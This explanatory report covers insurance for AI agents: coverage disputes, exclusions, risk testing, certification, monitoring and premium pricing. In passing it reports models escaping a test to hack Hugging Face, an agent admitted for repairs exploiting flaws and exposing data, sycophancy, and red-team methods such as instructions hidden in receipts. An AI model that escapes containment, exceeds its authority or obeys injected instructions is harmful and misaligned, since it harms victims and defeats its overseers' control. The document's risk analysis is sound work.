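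The term "hack" is harder to apply when the agent belongs to the victim. Claims Journal describes a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The insurer can argue that the agent had permission to be there, and the company can reply that it permitted only repairs. The outcome may depend on how the policy defines "user". After the Hugging Face incident, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check that definition, because a policy that defines users as employees and contractors might not cover a rogue agent's actions.

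Suppose instead that Hugging Face sued OpenAI, and OpenAI claimed on a professional liability policy, which covers errors in the technology or services a company provides. But OpenAI was running an internal test, and Hugging Face had no contract with it. OpenAI and its insurer could also disagree about what the error was. The models were being tested on hacking and did it well, so the more obvious error was the weak containment, for which people were responsible. The insurer might add that OpenAI deliberately switched off the guardrails, and that liability policies do not cover intended harm. OpenAI could reply that it intended a sealed test, not a break-in. OpenAI's argument seems stronger, because taking a risk is different from intending the damage.

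OpenAI's general liability policy would probably not pay, because the break-in caused no reported injury or physical damage. If the models had also shut down a cooling system and ruined some servers, that damage would fall within the policy, and an exclusion like CG 40 47 could decide the claim. OpenAI would say that the damage arose out of faulty containment, the insurer would say that it arose out of AI, and both would be right. Phillips warns that a broad exclusion could let an insurer contest a claim even when human error was the main cause. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes Nick Studer of the insurance broker Marsh, who thinks it will often be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss.

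Shareholders might also sue OpenAI's directors for supervising the tests badly or overstating how safe the tests were. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that directors' liability insurance may cover claims that a company exaggerated its AI's abilities. A claim about overstated safety would be similar, and coverage would not depend on whether the break-in was a hack. But Berkley's wording could exclude such a claim, since the safety statements concerned the use of AI.

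Zhu proposes agreeing in advance how different policies will divide a loss with several causes. Vanguard AI, a product from the insurer Chaucer and the specialist Armilla, already does this. It combines cyber and technology liability coverage with separate AI liability coverage, and sets rules for sharing losses between them. Zhu would also require policyholders to keep logs, approval records and model versions, because these often show who or what caused a loss. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions, along with $100 million in computing power for community defences. According to CSIS, OpenAI has not agreed.

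Insurers have kept offering cyber coverage after the year's incidents, and Claims Journal found that most were clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI. QBE said its cyber policies still cover a conventional cyber incident that AI sets off, and Beazley said it was developing new coverage. Some insurers were discussing narrower exclusions, including for agents that work as designed but make a costly decision. On 10 July, before either company had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Verisk confirmed that ISO was working on exclusions for agents. CSIS nevertheless presents this work as part of the market's reaction to the incident.

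### What a deployer can buy

Specialist coverage comes mainly from managing general agents, companies that design and sell policies while insurers bear most or all of the losses. AIUC, which launched publicly in July 2025, offers up to $50 million per customer. It advertises coverage for false statements, intellectual property infringement and data leaks by AI agents, and ties the policy to an audit against its own standard. Armilla launched its liability policy in April 2025 with backing from insurers at Lloyd's, and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026. The policy covers third-party claims when an AI system performs poorly or makes a serious error, even without a security breach.

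Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold a different kind of coverage, called aiSure, since 2018. The seller of an AI system guarantees its performance to customers, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. For example, a seller might promise that its system will identify 95% of fraudulent refund requests. If the measured rate fell to 90%, the customer would receive a payment without having to prove negligence. This coverage works well for tasks where performance is easy to measure, but it may miss the failures that matter most for agents. An agent that handles 99.9% of refunds correctly could meet its target and still send $3 million to the wrong people.

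Other products are narrower. Testudo, which began selling coverage in January 2026, insures companies against lawsuits over their use of generative AI. In March 2026, HSB, a Munich Re company, launched liability coverage for small businesses that use AI, but offers it through other insurers and subject to regulators' approval. AXA XL added AI coverage to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, which excludes a shop that just uses ChatGPT.

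An announced policy may have no buyers yet, and customers offered a limit of $50 million may typically buy less. Some sales are public. AIUC says it insures the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, and Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. But Kenneally says that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, more than 90% said they needed such coverage, though this does not show that they bought it.

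Evidence about claims is even scarcer. In October 2026, Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, described "very limited claim activity to date". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no specialist product with a published record of losses. AIUC and Armilla had been selling this coverage for less than two years, and Munich Re does not publish separate figures for aiSure. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these companies' policies pay as buyers expect, or whether their prices are high enough to cover claims.

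Leung and colleagues also mapped what insurers say they cover. They compared 55 threats with a set of 26 products, ordinary policies and exclusions, which gave 1,430 combinations. For 969, they found no relevant public position. Of the other 461, they classed 52.7% as affirmative coverage, 27.5% as silent and 19.7% as excluded. They treat the affirmative share as an upper limit because they counted a threat as covered if a company's marketing named it. Based on AIUC's material, they classed 44 of the 55 threats as affirmatively covered, but a customer would need to read the policy to know what AIUC had promised to pay.

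An earlier map, which the Geneva Association adapted from work by Aon, shows much less coverage. Across 14 AI risks and eight ordinary types of insurance, it marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. CSIS uses it to illustrate insurers' retreat, but the map dates from October 2025, before the ISO exclusions took effect. Many of its gaps probably reflect losses that those policies never covered, such as patent infringement under general liability. The two maps differ largely because Leung and colleagues included products made specifically for AI. Neither map is weighted by the size of the losses or the number of customers.

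Insurers also seem to cover what is easy to insure more than what goes wrong. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual decline in performance as conditions change, but Leung and colleagues found no cases caused by it in a companion study of 3,054 public incidents. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

### Are insurers leaving or preparing to return?

CSIS argues that insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing coverage. With earlier technologies, insurers eventually offered coverage to businesses that took precautions. But when a policy excludes AI, a company that improves its controls still gets no coverage. Many businesses treat uninsurable activities as forbidden, so CSIS expects exclusions to slow the adoption of AI without making it safer.

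The usual reply is that exclusions have to come first. As long as the shop's ordinary policy might pay the traders' claims at no extra charge, the shop has little reason to buy specialist coverage. Munich Re's head of AI insurance, quoted in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, predicts that exclusions will create "repurchase demand". Lam adds that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse some customers altogether. Munich Re sells the replacement coverage and Verisk writes the exclusions, so both have an interest in this view.

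Still, their argument is sound as far as incentives go. Silent coverage creates moral hazard without requiring precautions, so a solvent deployer that loses it has more reason to be careful. The main drawback is less compensation for victims, especially when the company responsible cannot pay.

The reply is weaker on whether new coverage will follow. Companies will buy back coverage only if it is on sale and they know they have lost it, and Kenneally believes that many do not know. Rosanes notes that specialist cyber policies were already on sale when ISO addressed cyber risk in general liability insurance. He reports that in August 2026 American businesses had no comparable "admitted" product for AI, meaning one from an insurer licensed in their state. Several specialist policies come from the less regulated surplus-lines market, where customers have weaker protection if the insurer fails.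 The switch from exclusions to widely available cyber policies took about 20 years, by CSIS's account, and agents are spreading much faster.

CSIS's own evidence shows that some insurers still cover AI risks. The British specialist CFC added explicit AI coverage to seven product lines in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters now ask about AI governance as a condition of coverage. McMullin expects competition to limit broad exclusions, since they make a policy less attractive, and thinks some insurers will instead charge for covering AI risks.

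The claim that insurers are retreating is therefore more accurate for general liability than for cyber insurance. Cyber and professional liability matter more for most agents' mistakes, and it is too early to say how far exclusions will spread there. Leung and colleagues think the market is splitting in two and propose a test of this view over the next year or two. Growth in specialist coverage while exclusions spread would support it, and cutbacks by the specialists after their first serious losses would weaken it.

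## How can an insurer find out how risky an agent is?

When an insurer sets the terms of a policy, the deployer knows how thoroughly it tested its agent and how closely its staff supervise it, but the insurer does not. Once the policy is in force, the deployer can raise the agent's spending cap or stop checking its work, and the insurer may not find out until a claim arrives.

### Hidden risk before the policy

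Suppose a market contains equal numbers of careful and careless deployers, and each faces at most one $1 million loss a year. A careful deployer has a 2% chance of that loss and a careless one has a 10% chance, so their expected losses are $20,000 and $100,000. A careful deployer would pay up to $50,000 for full coverage, because losing $1 million could ruin it.

An insurer that cannot tell the two groups apart has to charge everyone at least $60,000, the average of their expected losses. Coverage is worth only $50,000 to each careful deployer, so the careful deployers leave and the price rises to $100,000. This adverse selection leaves each careful deployer without coverage that would have cost the insurer only $20,000.

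With a $5,000 test that tells the groups apart, the insurer can bring the careful deployers back by offering them coverage for $25,000. That price includes the test and is half of what they were willing to pay. The careless deployers still pay $100,000.

The test does not have to be perfect. Suppose every deployer pays $5,000 to take it, and all the careful ones pass, along with 20% of the careless ones. Covering those who pass costs the insurer an average of ($20,000 + 0.2 × $100,000) ÷ 1.2, or about $33,300. Including the test fee, a careful deployer pays about $38,300 and still buys insurance. But if half of the careless deployers pass, a careful deployer would have to pay about $51,700, and the careful deployers stop buying insurance again.

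Akerlof's used-car market can collapse in the same way, though there the seller has the hidden knowledge. The price falls as a result, until owners of good cars stop selling. Akerlof also gave the example of health insurance for people over 65.

Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that insurers can sometimes sort their customers without testing them, by offering a choice of policies. In this market, an insurer might sell full coverage for $100,000, or coverage with a $700,000 deductible for $6,000, which is 2% of the $300,000 the insurer would still cover. Careful deployers would take the cheaper policy. A careless deployer that took it would save $94,000 in premium but expect to pay $70,000 a year towards the deductible. It would choose full coverage only if avoiding the risk of a $700,000 loss were worth at least the $24,000 difference to it.

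This method leaves the safest customers with the least coverage. It also fails with a company that has few assets, because a deductible the company could never pay won't deter it from buying the cheap policy. A good test avoids both problems.

Some evidence suggests that agents differ enough in risk for an insurer to benefit from telling them apart. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* estimated what would happen if an insurer charged one flat price for agents in different jobs. Customers whose agents process documents or operate websites would subsidise those with financial agents by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, then leave the pool. These amounts depend on loss sizes that the study had to assume, so they are less reliable than the direction of the result.

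An insurer can easily see what job an agent does, but it is harder to compare the risks of two agents that do the same job. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for AIUC, gives the example of two voice agents that give customers financial advice, only one of which has strong filters on its answers and suitable human oversight. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The models were about equally capable, but the results varied widely, apparently because their safeguards differed. The experiment covered only one kind of loss, but it suggests that testing can reveal differences that a product description would not.

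In the meantime, insurers may be too optimistic about their customers. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions of different companies, and underwriters may have picked better customers than average. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

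### From questionnaires to deliberate faults

The cheapest tool is a questionnaire. For the shop's refund agent, the insurer would ask whether the agent pays refunds itself or only recommends them, how often employees overrule it, and who is responsible for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests also asking whether that person can explain basic precautions such as the "rule of two", under which an agent should never have more than two of three risky powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. The refund agent breaks this rule because it reads strangers' complaints, sees customers' records and moves money. But applicants often answer wrongly, through misunderstanding or dishonesty, and their answers describe the agent only as it was when they completed the questionnaire.

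An audit checks the answers against evidence. The auditor might look at the agent's settings, the record of who approved its last update, and the logs of refunds that employees stopped. The auditor could find, for example, that a spending cap exists only in the company's written policy. But confirming that a safeguard exists does not show how well it works.

Benchmarks measure behaviour on standard sets of tasks that many models attempt, so an insurer can compare the model inside the shop's agent with others and see whether newer versions are improving. They cannot show how the shop's own instructions, data and payment system affect the agent's behaviour. According to the paper, benchmarks are useful for a first sorting of applicants but less useful for pricing cover for a particular agent.

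A performance evaluation tests the complete agent on the work it will do. The tester could give the agent thousands of realistic complaints and count the wrong refunds. This probably provides the most useful evidence about frequent mistakes, but little about rare ones. If the agent handles 3,000 independent test cases without a serious error, the tester can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about one in 1,000. A shop that pays 50,000 refunds a year could still expect as many as 50 serious errors.

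Red teams look for rare failures by trying to cause them. They might pose as a persuasive customer, hide instructions to the agent in an attached receipt, or keep arguing until it gives in. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends long conversations, because an agent that refuses the first request may agree to the tenth. A successful attack reveals a loss that the agent could cause, but not necessarily the largest one, since a better attacker might do more damage. A spending cap that the agent cannot change gives a firmer upper limit on losses. Red teaming also does not show how often criminals will try such attacks.

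In deliberate fault injection, or chaos testing, testers cause a failure on purpose to see what happens next. Engineers at Netflix, Amazon and Google developed it for large computer systems. At the shop, a tester could make the fraud-checking agent approve every request, then see whether the refund agent notices, stops and alerts an employee, or instead empties the account. Of these tools, only this one is designed mainly to show whether one agent's failure spreads to others. However, testers can only test faults they think of, and they can rarely include other companies' agents.

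An outside tester who can only send complaints to the refund agent will learn less than one who can also inspect its settings and logs. The paper proposes lower premiums for applicants that grant deeper access. The discount may also help with adverse selection, because careful deployers have less to fear from an inspection.

A more basic objection is that the tests may not predict insured losses. An agent that makes many $20 mistakes will score badly but may never cause a loss above the deductible, while another may pass almost every test and then make one $1 million mistake. Claims also depend on whether anyone notices the harm and whether a court awards damages. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* itself predicts that insurers will need early, labour-intensive auditing to learn which tests best forecast losses. Until then, an insurer cannot know whether its test wrongly passes 20% of careless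 deployers or half of them, and in the example that error rate determines whether careful deployers buy coverage.

Some agents may also be too unpredictable to test in this way. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* limits its method to agents with a fixed role, such as translating or reviewing code. It advises against ordinary insurance for agents that explore freely, improve themselves or set new goals, because insurers have no comparable cases to learn from.

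### The AIUC-1 standard

If every insurer designed its own tests, applicants would have to repeat much of the work each time they asked for a quote. A shared standard avoids this, but most AI standards were not made for insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares four standards and notes that one of them, AIUC-1, belongs to AIUC, which employs three of the paper's authors. The four differ, for example, in how they treat false statements by an agent. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention false statements and requires only that an organisation define and document how it checks its system. The risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identifies the problem and recommends safeguards, but it is voluntary. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, covers false statements only under a general rule about checking outputs.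 AIUC-1 recommends specific safeguards and requires the agent to pass outside tests.

The version of AIUC-1 released in July 2026 has 51 current requirements, which cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. That month, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response describes how the standard would apply to an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The company running the agent would have to show that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that it has a transaction limit, and that the system records each use of a tool. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive payments is only a supplementary control, so an agent could be certified even if it pays refunds that no employee has seen.

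The company seeking certification chooses an auditor accredited by AIUC, such as Schellman. The auditor collects evidence and writes a report. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI offers an audit of a company's policies, processes and operating controls. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says auditors must also review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, using what Schellman describes as thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC also decides whether to issue the certificate.

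An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months but stays valid only if technical testing takes place at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a company with a certified customer-service agent. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, while ISO 42001 will probably change about once every five years, according to the paper.

No public evidence shows that certified agents cause fewer losses. Leung and colleagues found no specialist insurance product with a published loss record, so outsiders have no loss records to compare. If 5% of uncertified agents and 2.5% of certified agents led to a claim each year, a study would need about 900 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. Even then, the certified group might have fewer claims only because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. AIUC told the Financial Stability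 Board that certification does not guarantee safety.

The security executive Lenny Zeltser doubts whether the arrangement will keep auditors strict. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he points out that auditors compete for repeat business from the companies they assess. He adds that promises of a quick and easy audit have already damaged confidence in SOC 2, an older report on companies' security controls. Applicants also decide which agent to submit and which of its tools the audit will cover. Accreditation by an independent body might help, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that few, if any, of the more than 500 British firms selling AI assurance are accredited by the national accreditation service.

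AIUC's position is more unusual because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that goes with them. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that AIUC's staff also help applicants find and fix weaknesses before certification. This may well make the agents safer, but it means AIUC is partly judging its own work. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

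AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. That reason would be stronger if AIUC paid the claims. According to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, AIUC earns commission on policies that a partner insurer underwrites, and only part of that commission depends on how the policies perform. A bad year would reduce AIUC's income and damage its reputation, but the partner would pay the claims. The partner therefore has more reason than AIUC to check the test results against the claims it pays.

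A certificate can also cover a different setup from the one being insured. If the shop bought its refund agent from a certified vendor, the tests may have covered the vendor's usual settings rather than the shop's payment account and spending cap, so an insurer covering the shop would still have to check those. AIUC similarly says that financial companies cannot rely on a supplier's certificate to show that their own systems are set up properly.

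### Hidden conduct during the policy

A careful deployer may stop being careful once it has coverage. Suppose the careful deployer in the earlier example spends $30,000 a year on testing and supervision, which reduces its chance of a $1 million loss from 10% to 2%. The table shows its expected yearly cost under different policies, each with a fixed premium that assumes the deployer will take care.

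| | With care | Without care | What the deployer does |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No insurance | $50,000 | $100,000 | Takes care |
| Full coverage for $20,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | Stops taking care |
| $400,000 deductible, coverage for $12,000 | $50,000 | $52,000 | Takes care |

With full coverage, the deployer saves $30,000 by stopping its precautions, and the insurer's expected payments rise from $20,000 to $100,000. An insurer that expects this will charge $100,000 from the start. Even a deployer that intends to stay careful then cannot buy full coverage at a fair price, because it cannot prove that it will stay careful.

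The $400,000 deductible solves the problem by leaving the deployer with enough of the loss to make precautions worthwhile. Precautions reduce the chance of paying the deductible by eight percentage points, which saves the deployer an expected 0.08 × $400,000 = $32,000 a year, slightly more than they cost. Any deductible below $375,000 would be too small. The disadvantage is that the deployer, who wanted insurance against a ruinous loss, still has to bear $400,000 of it.

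In 1979, the legal scholar and economist Steven Shavell identified two partial remedies for moral hazard. The insurer can leave part of the loss with the policyholder, or it can observe how much care the policyholder takes. If this insurer could see that the deployer was maintaining its precautions, it could safely sell full coverage for $20,000.

A policy can therefore make precautions a condition of coverage. The shop's policy might require it to keep the spending cap on, record every refund and have an employee review a sample each week. Precise conditions are easier to enforce than a general duty to supervise the agent properly. But they may become outdated, and a shop can meet them without taking much care, for example by telling an employee to approve the weekly sample without reading it.

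### Watching the agent between tests

Repeat testing shows whether the agent still behaves as it did when the policy began. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends performance evaluations or red teaming every quarter and a full audit every year. Policyholders would get time to fix any problems before a second check, with help from the insurer's staff. Those that failed to fix them would face a higher premium or lose their coverage at renewal.

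An agent can change the day after a test. If an update raises the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 2% to 10%, taking three months to discover it adds $20,000 to the expected loss, as much as the agent's original expected loss for a year. Some changes come and go too quickly for quarterly testing to catch. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the update about a week later after many people found it sycophantic. A refund agent built on that model might have approved refunds more readily than usual that week.

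AIUC proposes testing an agent again after any important change, such as a new model or model version, new instructions or tools, a higher transaction limit, or a new group of customers, and also after a near miss. The testers would usually repeat only the tests that the change might affect. AIUC-1 also requires companies to name someone who must approve important changes, and suggests that a 10% change in test performance could count as one. These rules work only for changes that the deployer makes or hears about, so they do not help when a model provider alters a model without notice.

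To judge how risky an agent is, insurers need telemetry, meaning automatically collected records of what the agent does and how much it is used. Car insurers already collect similar records about driving. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers get telemetry from model providers and cloud companies, which already hold much of it. A provider could report which model version the shop uses, whether the model's safety filters are on, and how often they block a request. Records of the agent's actions could show how many payments it makes and whether employees still approve the large ones. If the refund agent began giving investment advice, a summary of the topics it discusses could reveal this before anyone complained.

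Telemetry would also help the insurer measure how much risk it has taken on. A shop's staff and revenue may stay the same while its agent goes from 100 refunds a month to 10,000. AIUC's partners report that use often jumps when a company moves from a trial to everyday operation, though this evidence is anecdotal.

These records have gaps. A provider may see that the agent called the payment tool but not whether the customer deserved a refund. It sees nothing if the shop runs a downloadable model on its own computers, and only some of the activity if the agent switches between providers. The provider may also be a defendant after an accident, which gives it a reason to share records selectively.

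Monitoring can also expose private information. Customers' complaints may mention illnesses, addresses or bank accounts, and the shop's instructions to its agent may contain trade secrets. AIUC advises against relying on word-for-word records of a model's reasoning, partly for this reason and partly because the displayed reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. It prefers records of inputs, outputs, tool use, permissions and human approvals. These records are easier to verify, but the inputs would still include the complaints.

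An insurer would need much less than the full records for everyday monitoring. It could detect many changes in risk from the number of refunds, their total value, the largest payment and the share that employees reversed, without seeing customers' names. The shop could keep the full records and release them only after a claim. This would protect privacy better than sending everything to the insurer, but a dishonest shop would have time to alter the logs unless someone else held a copy or the system made tampering visible.

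### Investigation after a claim

An insurer that cannot watch a deployer all year can still investigate after a loss. Suppose full coverage costs $20,000, but the policy pays nothing if the deployer abandoned its precautions, which cost $30,000. A careless deployer has a 10% chance of a $1 million loss. If investigators have a 30% chance of discovering the carelessness, the deployer's expected cost is $20,000 + 0.10 × 0.30 × $1,000,000 = $50,000, the same as the premium plus precautions. If the chance of discovery is any higher, taking care costs less, so investigations can discourage carelessness even if they often fail to detect it.

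Threatening to refuse payment is less attractive for liability insurance, because a refusal may leave the victims with nothing. An insurer could instead pay the victims and then recover some of the money from the policyholder, if the law and the contract allow it. This would still penalize a careless company, provided it has money left.

Either approach requires good evidence. An investigator would reconstruct what the agent read, which tools it used and who approved its actions. To separate the model's fault from the shop's, the investigator could give the model the same complaint without the shop's instructions and tools. If the model still makes the mistake, the provider's part of the system is more likely to be the cause. Some evidence may disappear before anyone looks. For example, a web page that contained hidden instructions for the agent may have changed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*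 predicts that few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation, but recommends keeping the logs available for those that are.

### Sharing records of incidents

A single insurer may see too few claims to learn which tests and precautions matter, so the paper proposes a shared database. Each entry would list the agent, the model it used, the harm, the estimated cost and the causes. With enough entries, insurers could check whether agents that did badly in red teaming later caused larger losses, which would address the main objection to using such tests.

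Public records cannot yet show an insurer how risky a particular agent is. AIUC used several public sources to compare AI incidents with AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. AIUC considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and an insurer cannot use an industry-wide average to identify which companies are careful. Public databases also rarely give the dollar cost of an incident. Many lawsuits end in private settlements, and many failures go unnoticed because an agent that makes a mistake often keeps working and produces plausible results.

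Other industries have pooled such information successfully. In the United States, malpractice insurers shared confidential claims with anaesthesiologists, who used them to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted those practices got premium reductions of 15% to 25%. NASA runs an aviation reporting system that protects the identity of those who report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that sharing should be easier for AI than for cyber security, since an AI's rate of false statements reveals no personal data and gives attackers little help. This is true of simple error rates, but a detailed account of how someone tricked a refund agent could help other thieves until other shops fix the same weakness.

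The larger obstacle is competition. An insurer with better data can choose better customers, so it has little reason to share that data with rivals. A federal statute already lets American insurers pool claims data, so competition law is not the barrier. The paper argues that data about AI loses its value within months, which makes withholding it less worthwhile. But an insurer may value even a few months' advantage in a new market.

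Deployers have their own reasons to stay silent, especially about near misses that nobody outside the company noticed. AIUC has proposed a common way to classify near misses, including what failed, how long it took to detect, and which safeguard prevented a loss. If the shop's spending cap stopped a $3 million error, a record of it would be valuable evidence that the precaution worked. Companies are unlikely to volunteer many such reports if customers or lawyers can use them, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* concludes that governments will have to require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but much of that information goes only to the authorities, so insurers cannot use it to set their terms.

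## How is a premium set, and when does it change behaviour?

An insurer with test results and some incident records still has to turn them into a price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* offers a schematic formula for this:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The expected loss is the average cost of a failure (severity) multiplied by the chance of a failure in one task (probability) and the number of tasks (exposure). The system factor adjusts the expected loss for the agent's design and safeguards. The sector factor adjusts it for the line of business, since a mistake in financial services is more likely to bring in regulators than one in stock-keeping. The accumulation loading is a charge for the risk that one cause leads to losses for many policyholders at once.

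Suppose a payments company has an agent that handles 2 million tasks a year. All the values here are invented.

| Term | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---:|
| Severity × probability × exposure | $50,000 × 1/500,000 × 2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| System factor | 0.8, for good safeguards | $160,000 |
| Sector factor | 1.5, for financial services | $240,000 |
| Accumulation loading | 1.25 | $300,000 |
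| Profit margin | 0.25, so divide by 0.75 | $400,000 |

The company pays $400,000 to cover an average of four failures a year. The formula has no separate term for the insurer's expenses, so the $100,000 margin has to pay for those too.

The system factor is easy to misuse. If the failure rate came from testing the agent with its safeguards on, multiplying by 0.8 gives the company credit for the same safeguards twice. Without claims data, the 0.8 is also a matter of judgement. Property insurers have a more settled method for fire risk, in which the Insurance Services Office scores each community's fire protection on a scale from 0 to 105.5. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a similar score for agents.

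Because the insurer measures exposure by use, the premium is 20 cents a task, which gives the company an immediate reason to keep the agent off tasks worth less than that. If the insurer based the premium on the company's revenue instead, an extra million tasks would not raise it until renewal.

### When a discount pays for a safeguard

Suppose the company can buy a safeguard that costs $150,000 a year and halves the number of failures. If the insurer also halves the $400,000 premium, the company saves $200,000 and comes out $50,000 ahead. If the insurer caps the discount at 25%, the company saves only $100,000 and ends up $50,000 worse off. The discount has to reach 37.5% for the safeguard to pay for itself.

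Cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which takes the figure from other sources, but that would not be enough here. Nuclear insurers' prices have differed by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports, which would be enough, with only $10,000 to spare. Both figures are maximums, and the cyber discount rewards a set of precautions, including backups and stronger logins. A 25% discount can still pay for many cheap precautions, but companies will leave the expensive ones undone.

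An insurer may have good reasons to discount the premium by less than half. In the example, halving the failures saves only $120,000 in expected claims, before the accumulation loading and the margin. An insurer that passed on just this saving would cut the premium by 30%. The company would then buy the safeguard only if it expected to avoid at least another $30,000 in uninsured losses, such as lost customers.

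The insurer may also doubt that the safeguard works, and a year of claims will not show whether it does. If failures are independent, a company that averages four a year will have two or fewer in about one year out of four by chance. The insurer needs other evidence. Filters that look for suspicious text can miss a cleverly worded attack. CaMeL, a design that separates an agent's instructions from the untrusted material it reads, gives firmer guarantees, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that it should earn a larger discount.

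### Failure rates without a claims history

Severity is the easier term in the formula to estimate because insurers can use older claims as a guide. For example, a chatbot that copies a protected text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes using performance evaluations to estimate the probability of a loss until there are enough claims to build claims tables. Evaluations measure the current version of a particular agent, while a table of past claims averages over many agents and may describe models that nobody uses any more.

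The failures an insurer pays for are rare, which makes their rate hard to measure by testing. To be 95% confident that the payments agent fails no more than once in 500,000 tasks, testers would need about 1.5 million tasks without a failure. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the rate could still be about one in 1,000, which would make the premium $200 million. Testing can show which of two agents makes more small mistakes, but small mistakes may not predict expensive ones.

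Public data might at least show whether failures are becoming more or less common. AIUC, which benefits if agents look insurable, estimates that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025. In the index it built for this estimate, incidents rose to 3.8 times their 2023 level, while usage rose to 19.3 times. The incident figure averages four series: reports in the public AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The usage figure combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and businesses' spending on models, with double weight on the spending.

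The fall in the ratio of incidents to usage holds up fairly well. AIUC recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell in all but one case. But the index has only three yearly points, and several series have no data for 2023. The index also adds together real harms, allegations in lawsuits and misuse that a company stopped in time. A company that looks harder for misuse will also report more of it. Most of the usage figures describe consumers talking to chatbots, so they may be a poor guide to agents at work.

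The only comparison that takes both numbers from the same company is much less encouraging. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's enforcement figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of enforcement to messages fell by only about 12%. Better detection may have raised the enforcement figures and hidden some improvement.

The index also counts incidents but not their cost. If the average incident cost five times as much in 2025 as in 2023, the expected loss per use would hardly have changed, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* itself holds that the worst losses are growing. An insurer could use the index as weak evidence of a trend, but not as the probability of an incident when calculating a premium.

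### Charging for the worst outcomes

A second agent might have a 2% annual chance of causing a single $10 million loss. Its expected loss is also $200,000, so with the same factors the formula would give the same $400,000 premium. But an insurer needs far more capital to cover a $10 million claim than a few $50,000 claims.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, the study that had to assume its loss sizes, includes an explicit charge for this tail risk:

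premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes

Here θ is an ordinary markup and λ sets how heavily the insurer charges for bad outcomes. This example uses θ = 0.05 and λ = 0.3, as the study does. The payments agent's worst 5% of years average nearly nine failures, or about $434,000 in losses, so the tail charge is $130,000 and the premium is $340,000. The second agent's worst 5% of years average $4 million in losses, so its tail charge is $1.2 million and its premium is $1.41 million.

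The insured unit in the study is also much smaller than a year's use. It is one task for one customer, together with the trace, the log of every step the agent took. The study uses this unit because the same model may do no damage in a test environment and a great deal in a live financial system, so the model's name cannot determine the price.

Software first sorts each step into a class, such as reading, writing or deleting. It then scores the step on whether anyone can undo it, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it comes in the task, and how clearly the log would connect it to a loss. The score for whether anyone can undo the step multiplies the others, so a step that only reads a file adds no risk. The score for the whole task gives 60% weight to the average step and 40% to the riskiest fifth. A fixed curve converts this score into a chance of failure. The expected claim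 then depends on the customer's assets, the deductible, the policy limit and the strength of the evidence that the agent caused the loss.

In one worked example, a coding agent repairs a date error and then updates a company's live database. The first six of its ten steps only read files. Its estimated chance of failure stays below 6% until the ninth step, when it overwrites the live records without a trial run. The estimate then jumps to about 23% and ends at 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324, nearly half of it for tail risk. The premium seems too low by the study's own formula. A 22% chance of losing $29,200 means that the worst 5% of outcomes should average at least $29,200, but the calculation uses $18,327.

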